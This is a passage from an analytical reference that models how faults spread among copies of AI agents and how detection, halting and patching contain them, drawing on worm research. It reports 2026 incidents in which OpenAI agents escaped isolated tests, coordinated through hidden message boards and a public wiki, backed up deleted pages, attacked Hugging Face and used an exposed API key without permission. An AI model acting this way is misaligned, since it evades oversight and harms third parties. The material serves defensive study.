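A more sensitive monitor raises δ, but it usually flags more healthy copies too. Healthy copies vastly outnumber affected ones at the start of an outbreak, so even a tiny false-positive rate can make most alarms false. The table compares two monitor settings for the invented fleet, using invented error rates.

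| Setting | Chance of flagging an affected copy, per day | Chance of flagging a healthy copy, per day | False alarms across the fleet | Copies affected at the first true alarm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cautious | 1% | 1 in 10 million | One every 100 days | 51 |
| Sensitive | 10% | 1 in 100,000 | One a day | 6 |

The sensitive setting catches the outbreak more than four days sooner. But if a real outbreak starts once a year, staff receive about 365 false alarms for each true one. If they can dismiss nine in ten of the false alarms after a quick check and halt the fleet for the rest, they order about 37 needless halts a year, compared with one every two or three years under the cautious setting. Whether earlier detection justifies the extra halts depends on what the fault does. It probably doesn't for an assistant that phrases things oddly, but it may for one that sends payments.

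A short check before a halt adds relatively few affected copies. In 30 minutes, their number grows by 1% in the first invented fleet and by 11% in the faster one. After the July 2026 incident described below, OpenAI adopted a rule that allows for such a check. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert from the company's monitors is false.

Operators can also use the sensitive setting but halt the fleet only when two flagged copies contain the same suspicious text. About 11 copies would be affected on average by the second report, still far fewer than 51, and two unrelated false alarms would seldom match. The rule is weaker against a fault that copies reword as they pass it on.

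Tests can make false alarms seem less of a problem than they are. If half the copies in a test are affected, a monitor that wrongly flags one healthy copy in 1,000 looks excellent, but in a fleet of 100,000 mostly healthy copies it would raise about 100 false alarms at every check. Wu and colleagues therefore ask for measurements at realistic failure rates, with false alarms and time to detection reported together. Operators could also watch the best-connected copies more closely, for much the same reasons that apply when choosing which copies to patch first.

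### Four signals before the Hugging Face intrusion was recognised

In July 2026 OpenAI agents broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been testing the agents' cybersecurity skills in environments it intended to be isolated. The agents had found a way to leave messages for one another in an internal store of software packages. The first message dates from 12 May, according to OpenAI's technical report, which also records what staff saw and did.

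| Date | What staff saw | What followed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| About 26 May | An internal team observed an agent using the message board and reaching the internet | The activity continued |
| 27 June | A security alert led responders to the test and the board | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | An alert after the package store failed | Staff took the store offline and rebuilt it; tests resumed on 7 July |
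| 19 July | An alert about unusual account activity | Staff began stopping the tests five and a half hours later |

Agents set up a new board on 8 July and compromised Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) cites Hugging Face's own timeline, which instead dates the attack from 9 to 13 July and includes about 17,600 actions. OpenAI connected the intrusion to its agents on 20 July, 69 days after the first message and 12 days after the new board appeared.

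The signals reached different people, and each looked like a smaller problem, so a model that treats the first report as the moment of detection would date detection too early, at 26 May. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response, and that the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand how significant the messages in early July were. It also says that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach, but it built that monitoring after it knew what to look for.

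Two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, examined the incident over six days at OpenAI's offices. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports roughly 1,200 agents on the new board between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of these agents took part in the attack, and the whole group sent over 70,000 messages and files.

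Those counts allow a rough upper limit on δ. If each agent was on the board for one day on average, the 1,200 agents ran for 1,200 copy-days without causing a report that staff recognised. At the 95% confidence level, δ was then at most about 0.0025 per day, a quarter of the rate in the invented fleet. If the average time on the board was actually two days, the limit would be half as high.

### Weeks of messages on a German wiki

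The second incident was on DSEWiki, a largely dormant German wiki for programmers, where OpenAI agents with web research tasks left one another answers and tips. Willison (2026) gives the main dates in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*. Agents began posting there on 24 May, and a moderator noticed on 2 June and started to clean up what looked like spam. Activity surged on 16 June, with about 13,000 edits over the following week, then dropped to zero on 22 June apart from a brief return on 1 and 2 July.

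The moderator noticed after nine days, before most of the edits were made, but could only delete pages, and the agents responded by making backups. A report can shorten an outbreak only if it reaches someone who can stop the AI copies.

The date OpenAI found out is disputed. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, reports that the activity stopped abruptly after visits to the site from addresses tied to OpenAI. The researchers who uncovered the edits inferred that staff had discovered the agents and shut them down. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident*, concludes that the company knew before the Hugging Face intrusion. OpenAI has not said when it found out. If the researchers are right, its detection delay was at most 29 days.

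Nobody has published how many agents were involved. Nolan puts the number of edits at more than 15,000, and TechSpot reports that the researchers reconstructed around 18,000 posts. Neither figure works in the detection formula, because one agent can make many edits.

### Which incidents show copies influencing one another

The strongest evidence comes from the Hugging Face case. Within a few hours of the first message, over 50 agents had found the new board. On 11 July one agent posted a working version of another's discovery, and hundreds of agents dropped other work to join the attack. Of the 533 agents active on the board in that period, over 90% joined quickly. Wijk and colleagues also traced the work of 30 randomly chosen agents and found that 9 had assignments that originated with a single coordinating agent.

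The agents also shared a trigger. No model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks (22%), and OpenAI found that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. Impossible tasks probably explain why so many agents looked for a way round the rules, but not why hundreds of agents with different tasks turned to the same target on the same day. In the models' terms, an outside trigger brought agents to the board, where contagion drew them into the attack.

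The spread was exponential only briefly. If "a few hours" means about six, the number of agents on the board at first doubled roughly every hour. At that pace it would have passed 1,200 the same night, but reaching that total took up to five days. Many later participants were from new sets of agents that OpenAI launched on 10 and 11 July, so the launch schedule limited the outbreak as much as contagion did.

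OpenAI's report also describes a fault spreading through training, a route that the compartment models leave out. The agents that built the July board had been trained while the earlier board was in use, and the company found that training had reinforced the habit of improvising ways to communicate. Rebuilding the package store removed the old messages but not the habit. The models treat new copies as susceptible, but these copies were already inclined to look for a board when they started.

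The evidence from DSEWiki is weaker. The agents clearly wrote for one another, and one posted the location of a backup page in case the original disappeared. It is unclear how they came to choose the same wiki. Willison suggests that later agents may have learned of it in training. Their arrival would then reflect a shared flaw, even if the exchange of answers afterwards was contagion.

In a third case, reported in Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception*, a single OpenAI model was answering a routine question about earnings in a California county when it found an exposed API key, a code that gives a program access to an online service, and used it without permission. OpenAI discovered this on 25 May. The case is relevant to how long others wait to hear about a fault, but it is not evidence of spread between copies.

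### Time to detect and time to tell others

In the Hugging Face case, detection was slow but disclosure was quick. Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, three days after the intrusion ended. OpenAI told Hugging Face on 20 July, the same day it connected its agents to the intrusion, and told the public on 21 July.

The outside researchers made the wiki activity public on 4 September, 74 days after it had largely stopped. Raphael Satter of Reuters reported that OpenAI officials had known for weeks, and OpenAI confirmed the next day that its agents had used wiki sites as message boards. In a statement reproduced in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, the company said it had regarded the incident as similar to examples of misbehaviour it had already shared. It also said that the field had no clear standard for reporting such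 cases.

In mid-September the company published six more incidents under a new disclosure framework. Based on the discovery dates in Financial Express, it published several of them, including the API key case, about 16 weeks after discovery, and the most recent after five weeks. The framework commits the company to publishing cases sooner, even before it has fully dealt with the behaviour.

If another operator runs the same model and has noticed nothing, its detection delay lasts until someone tells it about the fault. According to Nolan, the EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office within 15 days, and the most severe within two. The Commission has confirmed that it received a report on the wiki case but would not say when.

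Suppose a second operator has a fleet like the invented one, with 51 copies affected by the same contagious fault on the day the first operator recognises it. About 140 copies would be affected if the second operator were warned after two days, and about 44,000 if it were warned after 15. Even these figures assume that the AI Office warns the second operator on the day it receives the report.

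## How patch delay and patch speed set the size of an outbreak

Once staff detect a contagious fault, its further spread depends on the patch delay τ, the time from detection until patching starts, and the patch rate μ, the rate at which copies then receive the fix. The formulas below assume homogeneous mixing. The examples use the invented fleet of 100,000 copies (β = 0.6 and γ = 0.1 per day, so r = 0.5 per day and R0 = 6) and start with 50 affected copies at detection, about the average number when the first report arrives. All results for this fleet are this reference's own calculations.

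### Growth before the fix arrives

While few copies are affected, their number grows as e^(rt), so a patch delay of τ days multiplies it by

e^(rτ)

During a two-day patch delay, 50 affected copies grow to 136, and during a seven-day delay the number doubles just over five times, to about 1,660.

Because r is in the exponent, small errors in it change the forecast a lot. If the true growth rate were 0.4 per day, about 820 copies would be affected by the end of the seven-day delay, and at 0.6 about 3,300 would be. An error in the count at detection matters less, since a starting figure 20% too low makes the forecast only 20% too low.

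Staff can also reduce the exponent before they have a fix. If they reset copies three times as fast during the seven days (γ = 0.3), r falls to 0.3, and the fleet ends that period with about 410 affected copies instead of 1,660.

### Growth during the rollout

Suppose that each unpatched copy then receives the fix at rate μ, and that the fix protects susceptible copies but does not clean affected ones. After t days the unpatched share of the fleet is e^(−μt). While few copies are affected, nearly all the unpatched ones are susceptible, so

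dI/dt = (βe^(−μt) − γ)I

The number of affected copies keeps rising until βe^(−μt) equals γ, which happens when the unpatched share has fallen to 1/R0. That takes

ln(R0)/μ

days. In the invented fleet, operators have to patch five copies in six before the number turns down. With μ = 0.25 per day, which means an average wait of four days per copy, this takes 7.2 days. With μ = 0.05, an average wait of 20 days, it takes 36.

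Adding up the growth rate over that period gives (β/μ)(1 − 1/R0) − γ ln(R0)/μ. Since β/R0 is γ, the number of affected copies grows during the rollout by a factor of

exp([β − γ − γ ln R0]/μ)

This factor is 3.6 for μ = 0.25 and about 612 for μ = 0.05. The peak is the number at detection, multiplied by the growth during the delay and by this factor. The table compares this peak with a numerical solution of the full equations, in which susceptible copies can run short and reset copies wait for the fix like any others.

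| Patch delay | Patch rate per day | Peak by the formula | Peak by numerical solution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 days | 0.25 | 490 | 485 |
| 7 days | 0.25 | 6,000 | 5,350 |
| 2 days | 0.05 | 83,000 | 20,000 |
| 7 days | 0.05 | 1,010,000 | 42,000 |

The formula is about 12% too high when the peak is 5% of the fleet, and the error grows as the peak gets larger. In the last row it predicts ten times more affected copies than the fleet contains. A prediction that high means the patch came too late to stop the fault from spreading through much of the fleet. The patch still helped, because without one about 83,300 copies would stay affected.

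Solving the formula for τ gives a deadline. To keep the peak below 10,000 copies with μ = 0.25, operators have to start the rollout within about eight days of detection.

The number of affected copies falls slowly after the peak because only resets remove the fault from a copy that already has it. With a seven-day delay and μ = 0.25, the average number of affected copies takes fourteen weeks from the start of the rollout to fall below one.

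### A day saved before the rollout or during it

Let W be the average wait for the fix once the rollout has begun, which is 1/μ. The growth from detection to the peak is then

exp(r[τ + W(1 − ln(R0)/(R0 − 1))])

In the invented fleet, the factor in front of W is 0.64, so cutting the average wait by one day shrinks the outbreak as much as cutting the delay by 0.64 of a day. A day of rollout adds less to the outbreak than a day of delay because the early patches already slow the spread. The factor rises towards 1 for very contagious faults and is only 0.31 at R0 = 2, where the outbreak starts to shrink once half the fleet has the fix.

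With a seven-day delay and μ = 0.25, the formula gives a peak of about 6,000. Starting to patch a day earlier lowers the peak to about 3,600, while cutting the average wait from four days to three lowers it to about 4,300. To match the earlier start, operators would have to cut the wait to under two and a half days.

When a rollout is slow, patching faster can help more than starting earlier because there is more waiting time to cut. At μ = 0.05, patching 10% faster shortens the average wait by nearly two days and lowers the formula's peak by a factor of 1.8, which is more than starting a day earlier would. At μ = 0.25, the same speedup lowers the peak by a factor of only 1.12. In this fleet, patching 10% faster and starting a day earlier lower the peak equally when the average wait is about 17 days.

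The size of an outbreak also depends on how patches are distributed over time. A constant patch rate delivers most patches early, whereas a server that can handle only a fixed number per day delivers them evenly. If operators patched 12,500 copies a day for eight days, the average wait would again be four days, but the number of affected copies would grow by a factor of 5.3 during the rollout instead of 3.6.

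### Halting, cleaning and patching

The next table shows the effect of applying one remedy or a combination to the invented fleet from two days after detection, when 136 copies are affected.

| Remedy | Highest number affected | Number affected after 30 days |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Routine resets only (γ = 0.1) | 83,300 | 83,300 |
| Halt every copy | 136 | 136, none of them running |
| Faster resets, no patch (γ = 0.5) | 16,700 | 2,400 and rising |
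| Patch, no resets (μ = 0.25, γ = 0) | 1,450 | 1,450 |
| Patch and routine resets (μ = 0.25, γ = 0.1) | 485 | 75 |
| Patch and faster resets (μ = 0.25, γ = 0.5) | 141 | 0 |

Halting the whole fleet is the only remedy that stops the spread at once, but the users of all 100,000 copies lose service so that operators can contain 136 faulty ones. If operators restart the copies without cleaning them, the outbreak resumes where it stopped.

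Halting only some of the copies may not stop an outbreak. If operators stop a random 80% of copies, and contacts with a stopped copy simply fail, R0 falls from 6 to 1.2 and the fault still spreads among the rest. They would have to stop more than 83%. If the running copies contact one another instead, because a task needs some other assistant to answer, each affected copy has as many contacts as before and the halt doesn't lower R0 at all. Cutting the links between copies can also stop the spread, with less disruption, provided the copies can work alone.

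Faster resets alone fail in the table because γ = 0.5 is still below β. If each copy were reset once per day on average, the 136 affected copies would fall below one in about 12 days. The fleet would still be unprotected, so if staff missed one affected copy and went back to routine resets, that copy would have a five in six chance of starting a new outbreak.

Patching without resets stops new cases, but every copy that the fault has reached keeps it. The number of affected copies grows by a factor of about e^(β/μ), which is 11 here. Halving the patch rate squares this factor to about 120, ignoring the slowdown as susceptible copies run out.

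Vojnovic and Ganesh (2005), in *On the Race of Worms, Alerts and Patches*, found the same pattern for worms, programs that copy themselves between computers without human help. In their model, linked servers pass on alerts and supply patches to nearby computers. The number of computers a worm eventually infects grows about exponentially with the ratio of infection rate to patch rate. The patch rate needed to keep that number under a chosen limit grows only logarithmically with the number of servers, so larger networks of servers do not need much faster patching. The journal version, *On the race of worms, alerts, and patches* (2008), concludes that even worms that pick their targets at random require very fast patching, which leaves little time to distribute, verify and install each fix.

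The combination in the last row does so well because resets and patches act on the same threshold. Resetting copies five times as fast lowers R0 from 6 to 1.2, so operators need to patch only one copy in six before the number of affected copies falls, which takes less than a day at μ = 0.25. Faster resets are usually available before the patch is, so staff who start them during the delay slow the spread while they wait and then have fewer copies to patch before the outbreak shrinks.

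### Reaction times against Internet worms

In *Internet Quarantine* (2003), Moore, Shannon and colleagues studied how fast a response to an ordinary worm would have to be. They simulated Code-Red, which infected almost 360,000 web servers in 14 hours in July 2001, and compared two automatic responses that each took effect a set time after an infection. Under blacklisting, all other computers ignored the infected machine from then on. Under content filtering, they blocked anything that contained the worm's recognisable code, whichever machine sent it.

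Blacklisting resembles cleaning, because it removes one affected machine at a time. The worm dies out only if each infected machine infects fewer than one other before it is blocked, so the reaction time has to be shorter than 1/β. A simulated Code-Red machine tried ten random addresses a second. About 4.3 billion addresses existed and 360,000 of them were vulnerable, so it reached a vulnerable one about every 20 minutes. The simulations gave the same limit, with blacklisting holding the worm to 1% of vulnerable machines only if the reaction time was under 20 minutes. For the invented fleet the limit is 40 hours, if nothing else resets the copies.

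Content filtering resembles a patch that reaches every machine at the same instant. The worm spreads freely until filtering begins, then stops. In the simulations, filtering had to begin within two hours.

Faster worms leave less time to respond. To hold a worm ten times as fast as Code-Red to 10% of machines, blacklisting had to react within three minutes and filtering within 18. At a hundred times Code-Red's speed, filtering had to react within about two minutes. Moore and colleagues based these limits on the infection level that 95 in 100 simulations stayed below, because a few lucky early hits can put a worm well ahead of the average.

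These limits assume that every machine takes part. When a worm spread at Code-Red's speed and the reaction took two hours, filtering at the edge of three quarters of customer networks still let it reach more than a quarter of vulnerable machines in a day. When the 40 best-connected Internet providers filtered instead, it reached under 5%, because their networks carry traffic between the others. Against the worm ten times as fast, even the top 100 providers could not keep it below 18%, however quickly they reacted. They covered 98.9% of the paths between vulnerable machines, but according to a calculation made for this reference, the remaining 1.1% was enough for the worm to multiply more than a thousandfold in a day.

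Moore and colleagues expected little from patches during an outbreak, because people need days to write and test one, and it took 16 days to patch most of the machines vulnerable to Code-Red. They concluded that a defence had to detect and block a worm automatically within minutes. The faults measured among AI agents so far have mostly spread more slowly than such worms, but the number of agents on OpenAI's unauthorised message board doubled roughly every hour at first. At that pace, the number of affected agents would double 24 times during a one-day delay, enough to fill even a very large fleet.

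### When a self-spreading fix overtakes the fault

If a central rollout is too slow, the fix might travel from copy to copy as the fault does. Let φ (phi) be the number of copies per day to which one patched copy passes the fix while nearly all others lack it, and let P be the number of patched copies. Suppose the fix also cleans an affected copy that receives it. Then

dP/dt = φP(N − P)/N

dI/dt = βSI/N − γI − φPI/N

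At first P grows as e^(φt) and I as e^(rt). If the fix starts with P0 copies when the fault has I0, the two numbers are equal after

ln(I0/P0)/(φ − r)

days. The fix therefore overtakes the fault during the growth phase only if φ is greater than r, and the longer the fault's head start, the longer it takes. The number of affected copies begins to fall later still, when the patched share reaches (β − γ)/(β + φ).

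Suppose that in the invented fleet the fix spreads twice as fast as the fault (φ = 1.2 per day) and starts in ten copies, two days after detection. It catches up with the fault 3.7 days later, when each is in about 880 copies. The number of affected copies keeps rising for another three days, until the fix has reached 28% of the fleet, and peaks at about 2,500. That is five times the peak under a central rollout at μ = 0.25, because a self-spreading fix is slow at the start, when speed matters most, while the central rollout patches 22% of the fleet on its first day.

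Peer-to-peer patching can look far better when compared with a weak central system. Shakkottai and Srikant modelled both for a worm like Code-Red in *Peer to Peer Networks for Defense Against Internet Worms*. When a fixed group of servers delivered about 14,000 patches an hour, infections peaked at 230,000 of the 360,000 machines. When machines instead fetched the patch from one another, and it started in ten machines and spread twice as fast as the worm, infections peaked at 1,800.

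A self-spreading fix takes a time of about ln(N)/φ to reach much of a population of N machines, where φ is the rate at which the fix spreads. In that time, a worm spreading at rate β grows by a factor of e^(β ln(N)/φ), or N^(β/φ). If the fix spreads twice as fast as the worm, this factor is the square root of N, which for 360,000 machines is 600, the right order of magnitude. If the fix is no faster than the worm, the peak is a fixed share of the whole population, and in the simulation with equal speeds it was 110,000.

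Weaver and Ellis (2006), in *White Worms Don't Work*, are much more sceptical, mainly because they drop the assumption that the fix can clean an affected machine. Worm authors often close the hole behind them, which also locks out a fix that enters the same way, so each machine stays with whichever program reaches it first. They simulated 300,000 vulnerable machines and released an equally fast counter-worm from one machine once the original had infected 0.01% of them, or 30 machines. In the median run, the counter-worm saved less than 3% of the machines. At equal speeds the original's 30-to-1 lead persists, so the counter-worm should end up with about one machine in 31. If released at the same moment as the original, it would be expected to save half.

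A faster counter-worm would do better, but Weaver and Ellis argue that a worm's author can use any trick that speeds up the fix. Their argument does not apply to accidental faults, which have no author to respond. The outcome then depends on whether a copy that already has the fault will still accept the fix.

### Cowpox: a cure among image-reading agents

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Cowpox*, tested a self-spreading fix in the simulated world of *Agent Smith*, where agents chat in random pairs and pass images from album to album. The defender controls only a few agents, which use a language model to check their own answers for harmful content. When one of them finds some, it replaces the image responsible with a harmless "cure" image that agents are more likely to select from their albums than the harmful one. Other agents then store the cure and pass it on, and each is protected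 for as long as the cure stays in its album.

Let a be the share of affected agents and c the share of cured ones. Let ε (epsilon) be the chance that a cured agent cures an affected one in a chat, and η (eta) the chance that an affected agent makes a cured one relapse. If agents never lose an image by themselves, and the cure takes hold equally well in susceptible and affected agents, then

dc/dt = c[ε(1 − c) − ηa]/2

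Since a can never exceed 1 − c, the bracket is positive whenever ε is greater than η, and the cured share rises until every agent is cured. Wu, Zhang and colleagues prove that ε > η is sufficient for recovery. This condition does not determine how many agents the fault reaches first, because it does not include β. A cure with ε at 2% and η at 1% meets the condition, but a highly contagious fault would reach almost every agent before the cure had much effect.

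The experiments had the same weakness in a milder form. With 4 of 128 agents defended, the share of agents misbehaving peaked at 55 to 78%, depending on the attack and the type of cure, and fell to between 0 and 3% by round 50. Without the defence, it reached at least 99% and stayed high. But by round 32 the fault had affected 84 to 92% of agents at least once, compared with 94 to 100% without the defence. If each affected agent did its damage the first time it misbehaved, the defence would have prevented little of it.

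Part of the loss comes before any cure exists. If the fault spreads in random order, it reaches about a fifth of the 128 agents before it reaches the first of the four defended ones. More defended agents therefore help, and with 16 of them the peak fell to around 40%. With four defended agents in larger populations, the peak came later and was higher.

The checking model wrongly flagged harmless answers in 2.8% of all tests and missed harmful ones in 12.5%. Missed cases matter little, because a defended agent usually sees the harmful image again. *Cowpox* argues that false alarms matter little too, because so few agents do the checking. However, a cure made in error can spread beyond the agent that made it. In a population with no attack, the quality of the agents' answers hardly changed, which suggests that needless cures did little harm there. Defended agents also tended to keep choosing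 the same one or two cure images, which could make conversations monotonous.

All of these experiments took place in one simulated environment, and the cure relies on how agents there pick images from their albums. The warned agents in Papadopoulos and colleagues' experiments cured others by persuasion, so they did not need this mechanism.

### The Welchia counter-worm

In August 2003, a week after the Blaster worm appeared, someone released Welchia, a worm that entered Windows computers through the same flaw. It deleted Blaster, tried to download Microsoft's patch for the flaw, and restarted the machine. Its search for new targets flooded company networks with traffic. *'Friendly' Welchia Worm Wreaking Havoc* (Naraine, 2003) reports that the security firm Symantec saw severe disruption inside large companies and said the worm was preventing staff from cleaning up after Blaster. Welchia also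 used a second flaw, so it could still infect machines that had the Blaster patch.

The US Navy's network escaped Blaster because its antivirus software recognised the worm. Route Fifty's *Welchia worm slows Navy's net to a crawl* (2003) reports that Welchia, a second worm that was supposed to cure Blaster infections, then brought web services on 50,000 PCs almost to a standstill. Microsoft's patch had been available for a month, but the Navy was still testing it after bad experiences with earlier patches, and was preparing to install it that week. A Navy official said afterwards that it would have been nice to push the patch out "two days earlier".

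Weaver and Ellis add that Welchia left a back door on the machines it repaired, which makes it doubtful that its creator meant well. They also object to well-meant worms, because nobody can test one properly in the middle of an outbreak, a mistake in it spreads as far as the worm does, and entering other people's computers without permission is a crime in most countries. They propose a central patching system, installed with the owner's consent, that has a list of its machines in advance and need not search for them. They argue that any machine an operator could prepare to receive a friendly worm could run such a system instead.

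For most AI products, the operator already has a central channel for patches. A fix that spreads from copy to copy is more appealing where different people run the copies, as with personal agents on their own machines. But a copy that changes its memory or configuration because another copy tells it to can pick up faults the same way. Written warnings like those tested on OpenClaw would also tend to block a fix that arrives as advice.

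Shakkottai and Srikant's design avoids much of this problem. Each machine asks others for the patch and checks what it receives against a short fingerprint that the patch's provider sends directly. Copies of an AI system could share a fix in the same way without trusting one another, as long as ordinary software does the checking, not the model.

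## What slows patches to deployed AI systems

The patch rates of 0.25 and 0.05 per day in the invented fleet were assumptions. Real rates depend mainly on who has to install the fix. A company that serves a model from its own data centres can change it for every user. People who run agent software on their own machines must each update it, and anyone who has downloaded a model's weights can keep using the old version indefinitely.

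### Models served from one place

A provider that runs every copy itself can withdraw a bad change quickly. On 9 July 2025 OpenAI sent faulty code to a group of servers that mostly managed low-priority work but also handled part of the public service. OpenAI's *High error rates in gpt-4.1-mini API and ChatGPT Search* (2025) reports that the whole episode lasted 55 minutes that afternoon. Error rates were higher for about 20 minutes on one model and about 35 minutes in ChatGPT's search.

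Swapping a model's weights can take longer. After OpenAI recognised GPT-4o's flattery in April 2025, the patch delay was about a day, and rolling back to the old version took about 24 hours more. If users moved back at an even pace, they waited half a day on average, giving a patch rate of about 2 per day. In a calculation made for this reference, these values would let the 50 copies affected at detection in the invented fleet (100,000 copies, β = 0.6 and γ = 0.1 per day) grow to a peak of about 97. With a two-day delay and a patch rate of 0.05 per day, the peak was 20,000.

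Both repairs were quick because an earlier version without the fault existed. If every version has had the flaw, developers have to build and test a filter or a new model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three stages for a new model (research, use by staff and public release), with a safety review before each move to the next stage. The company has also held back models, including GPT-6.1 Astra, when it needed more time to meet its standards. If a repaired model has to pass the same reviews, these checks against new faults will also lengthen the patch delay.

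### What an emergency halt leaves unrepaired

A provider can stop the affected copies while staff prepare a fix. OpenAI's Control Room blocks model output to a research job within 35 seconds of a stop order. Raj attributes the delay to a cache that helps the system handle the volume of requests, and OpenAI wants to reduce the delay to zero.

Carrying out a stop faster would hardly change the size of an outbreak, because people take much longer to decide on a stop than the system takes to carry it out. On OpenAI's unauthorised message board, the number of agents at first doubled roughly every hour. At that pace, the 35 seconds needed to carry out a stop adds less than 1%. The 30 minutes that the company allows for checking an alert adds 41%, and the two and a half hours that staff took to stop a research run in September, as NDTV reported, multiplies the number by 5.7. The growth figures were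 calculated for this reference.

Halting an AI system stops a fault from spreading but doesn't reduce the number of copies that have it. If operators of the hypothetical fleet halted every copy for the seven days they spent on a fix, users would lose 700,000 copy-days of service.

Even the freeze depends on halting every copy that can spread the fault. Control Room stops one job at a time, so a harmful file that an agent saved before the stop can still reach agents in other jobs. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* adds that the research process may keep running after the stop, though without further output from the model. A script that the agent had already started could then finish running.

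Halting the system also does not remove the flaw. When OpenAI resumed its tests in July 2026 after a two-day pause, agents had a new message board a day later, probably because the pause had not changed the habits they had learned in training.

According to Raj, Control Room denies every request if it breaks down. That is the safer way to fail, but it means a fault in this halting system can stop all of OpenAI's research jobs that use a model. CIOL notes that OpenAI has not disclosed how often it uses the system to stop jobs or how many of those stops followed false alerts, so outsiders cannot estimate how much harm needless halts do.

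### Agent software that its owners run

OpenClaw includes the isolated container that stopped the spread in Zhang and colleagues' experiments, so the patch delay is effectively zero, but each owner has to turn the container on.

To find out how many owners turn the container on, Zhang and colleagues collected every OpenClaw configuration file publicly indexed on GitHub on 27 April 2026. Of the 104 files they found, 14 came from active deployments, 36 were backups of configurations that owners had once run, 49 were templates for others to copy, and five were in another format. After they removed duplicates and files their program could not read, 82 remained, and none had the container turned on.

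That result is based on few real deployments. Zero out of 36 backups is consistent with a true share of up to 10%, at the 95% confidence level. Zero out of 14 active deployments is consistent with up to 23%, calculated for this reference by the same method. Published files are also not a random sample of the more than 40,000 active agents, since cautious owners may keep theirs private.

In 29 of the 36 backups, the owners had restricted who could connect to the agent, but that does not help against a fault that arrives in a message from someone who already has access. None of the backups or active deployments limited the commands an agent could run, and Zhang and colleagues' tests showed that such limits still leave silent carriers.

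Inconvenience is part of the explanation. Zhang and colleagues found 14 public reports of trouble with the system that asks owners to approve commands. One owner was spending 20 to 30 minutes a day on approvals and switched to a weaker setting. Another reported that one of the security settings for commands had no effect in one version of the software. The container has a drawback too, because it discards configuration changes after each session, presumably including some that the owner wanted.

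New users inherit the gaps from templates. Of 393 community templates for an agent's standing instructions, 216 contained no security advice. Zhang and colleagues recommend that OpenClaw turn the container on by default and let owners opt out. New installations would then be protected from the start, but existing ones would be protected only when their owners updated, and perhaps not even then if the update kept their old settings.

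### How long organisations take to patch ordinary software

The OpenClaw survey covers a single date, so it gives no patch rate. The closest available figures are for ordinary software. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, keeps a list of flaws that attackers have already used. Tenable's *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026), a summary of Verizon's latest annual report on data breaches, gives the median time to patch these flaws as 43 days, up from 32. SecurityWeek reports that organisations patched only 26% of the listed flaws in 2025, down from 38% the year before.

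Some of Verizon's data came from Qualys, a security company that analysed more than a billion repair records. Abbasi (2026), in *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, reports that in 2025, 35% of cases were still open 28 days after CISA listed the flaw, up from 27% in 2024. About 9% of cases had no prospect of repair in the near future. Abbasi also gives a median of nine days from detection to repair. This is far shorter than 43 days, probably because it measures single cases, while the 43 days run until an organisation has removed a flaw everywhere.

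If owners patched at a constant rate, having 35% still unpatched after 28 days would mean a patch rate of 0.037 per day and an average wait of 27 days. That is slower than the slowest rollout in the invented fleet. At R0 = 6, the number of affected copies starts to fall once five in six have the fix. At this patch rate, that would take about 48 days by this reference's calculation.

The 9% of copies that stay unpatched are too few to sustain that outbreak, because each affected copy would cause only 6 × 0.09 = 0.54 new cases on average. The fault was more contagious when copies in the invented fleet also left contaminated notes behind, which raised R0 to 16. Each affected copy would then cause 16 × 0.09 = 1.44 new cases, so the fault could persist among the unpatched copies for as long as they kept running.

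Attackers often exploited flaws before organisations patched them. In 2025, organisations repaired only 12% of cases before CISA listed the flaw, so in the other 88% attackers were already using it somewhere while the machine was still unpatched. These figures don't show how many days attackers took to exploit a flaw, and they exclude flaws that attackers ignore, because those are never listed. Exploited flaws are now the most common way into an organisation's systems, accounting for 31% of the breaches in Verizon's data.

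These figures are a reasonable guide to agents that companies install and update themselves, but a poor one to centrally served models, which providers can change in hours. For personal agents, the true patching rate could be lower, because most owners have no security staff, or much higher if the software updates itself. Tenable and Qualys sell products for managing such flaws, so they have an interest in reporting that organisations are falling behind. The data may also be out of date. According to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR*, they cover incidents from November 2024 to October 2025, before the surge in AI-assisted searches for flaws.

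### Weights that nobody can recall

A developer who has published a model's weights can release a corrected version but cannot change or delete the copies on other people's machines. A company that runs a downloaded model for its customers can replace it for all of them at once, as a central provider would. The overall patch rate depends on thousands of companies and individuals, who each have to hear about the fault and decide to act. Some will have trained the weights further on their own data and would have to repeat that training on the corrected version.

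In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two US House committees warned that American companies would need years to remove Chinese downloadable models from their products. The Record describes their report in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*. Its examples of companies that use such models include Airbnb and DoorDash. A long removal time strengthens the chairs' political case, since they regard the models as a security risk and want to bar them from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. Replacing a model with a competitor's is also usually more work than installing a corrected version of the same one.

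Even so, with delays that long, a patch would do almost nothing to stop a contagious fault. If the average wait were two years, it would take about three and a half years for five in six copies to get the fix, while the hypothetical outbreak reaches most of the fleet in about a month. Holders of old weights would have to rely on filters or cut the links between copies.

### A fix for one input and not its variants

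If a routine in an ordinary program swaps the day and the month, a programmer can correct it, and every date it processes will then be right. The hypothetical bookkeeping assistant that misreads invoices has no such routine, because its mistake arises from the same weights that produce all its other behaviour. An engineer might add an instruction about dates with slashes and confirm that it works on the invoices that went wrong, but the assistant could still misread the next invoice because its dates have dots or because it is a scan.

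*Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (Majumdar and Chavan, 2026) models attacks on an AI system, but its counting applies equally to accidental failures. The paper defines a patch region as a family of inputs that one repair can address.

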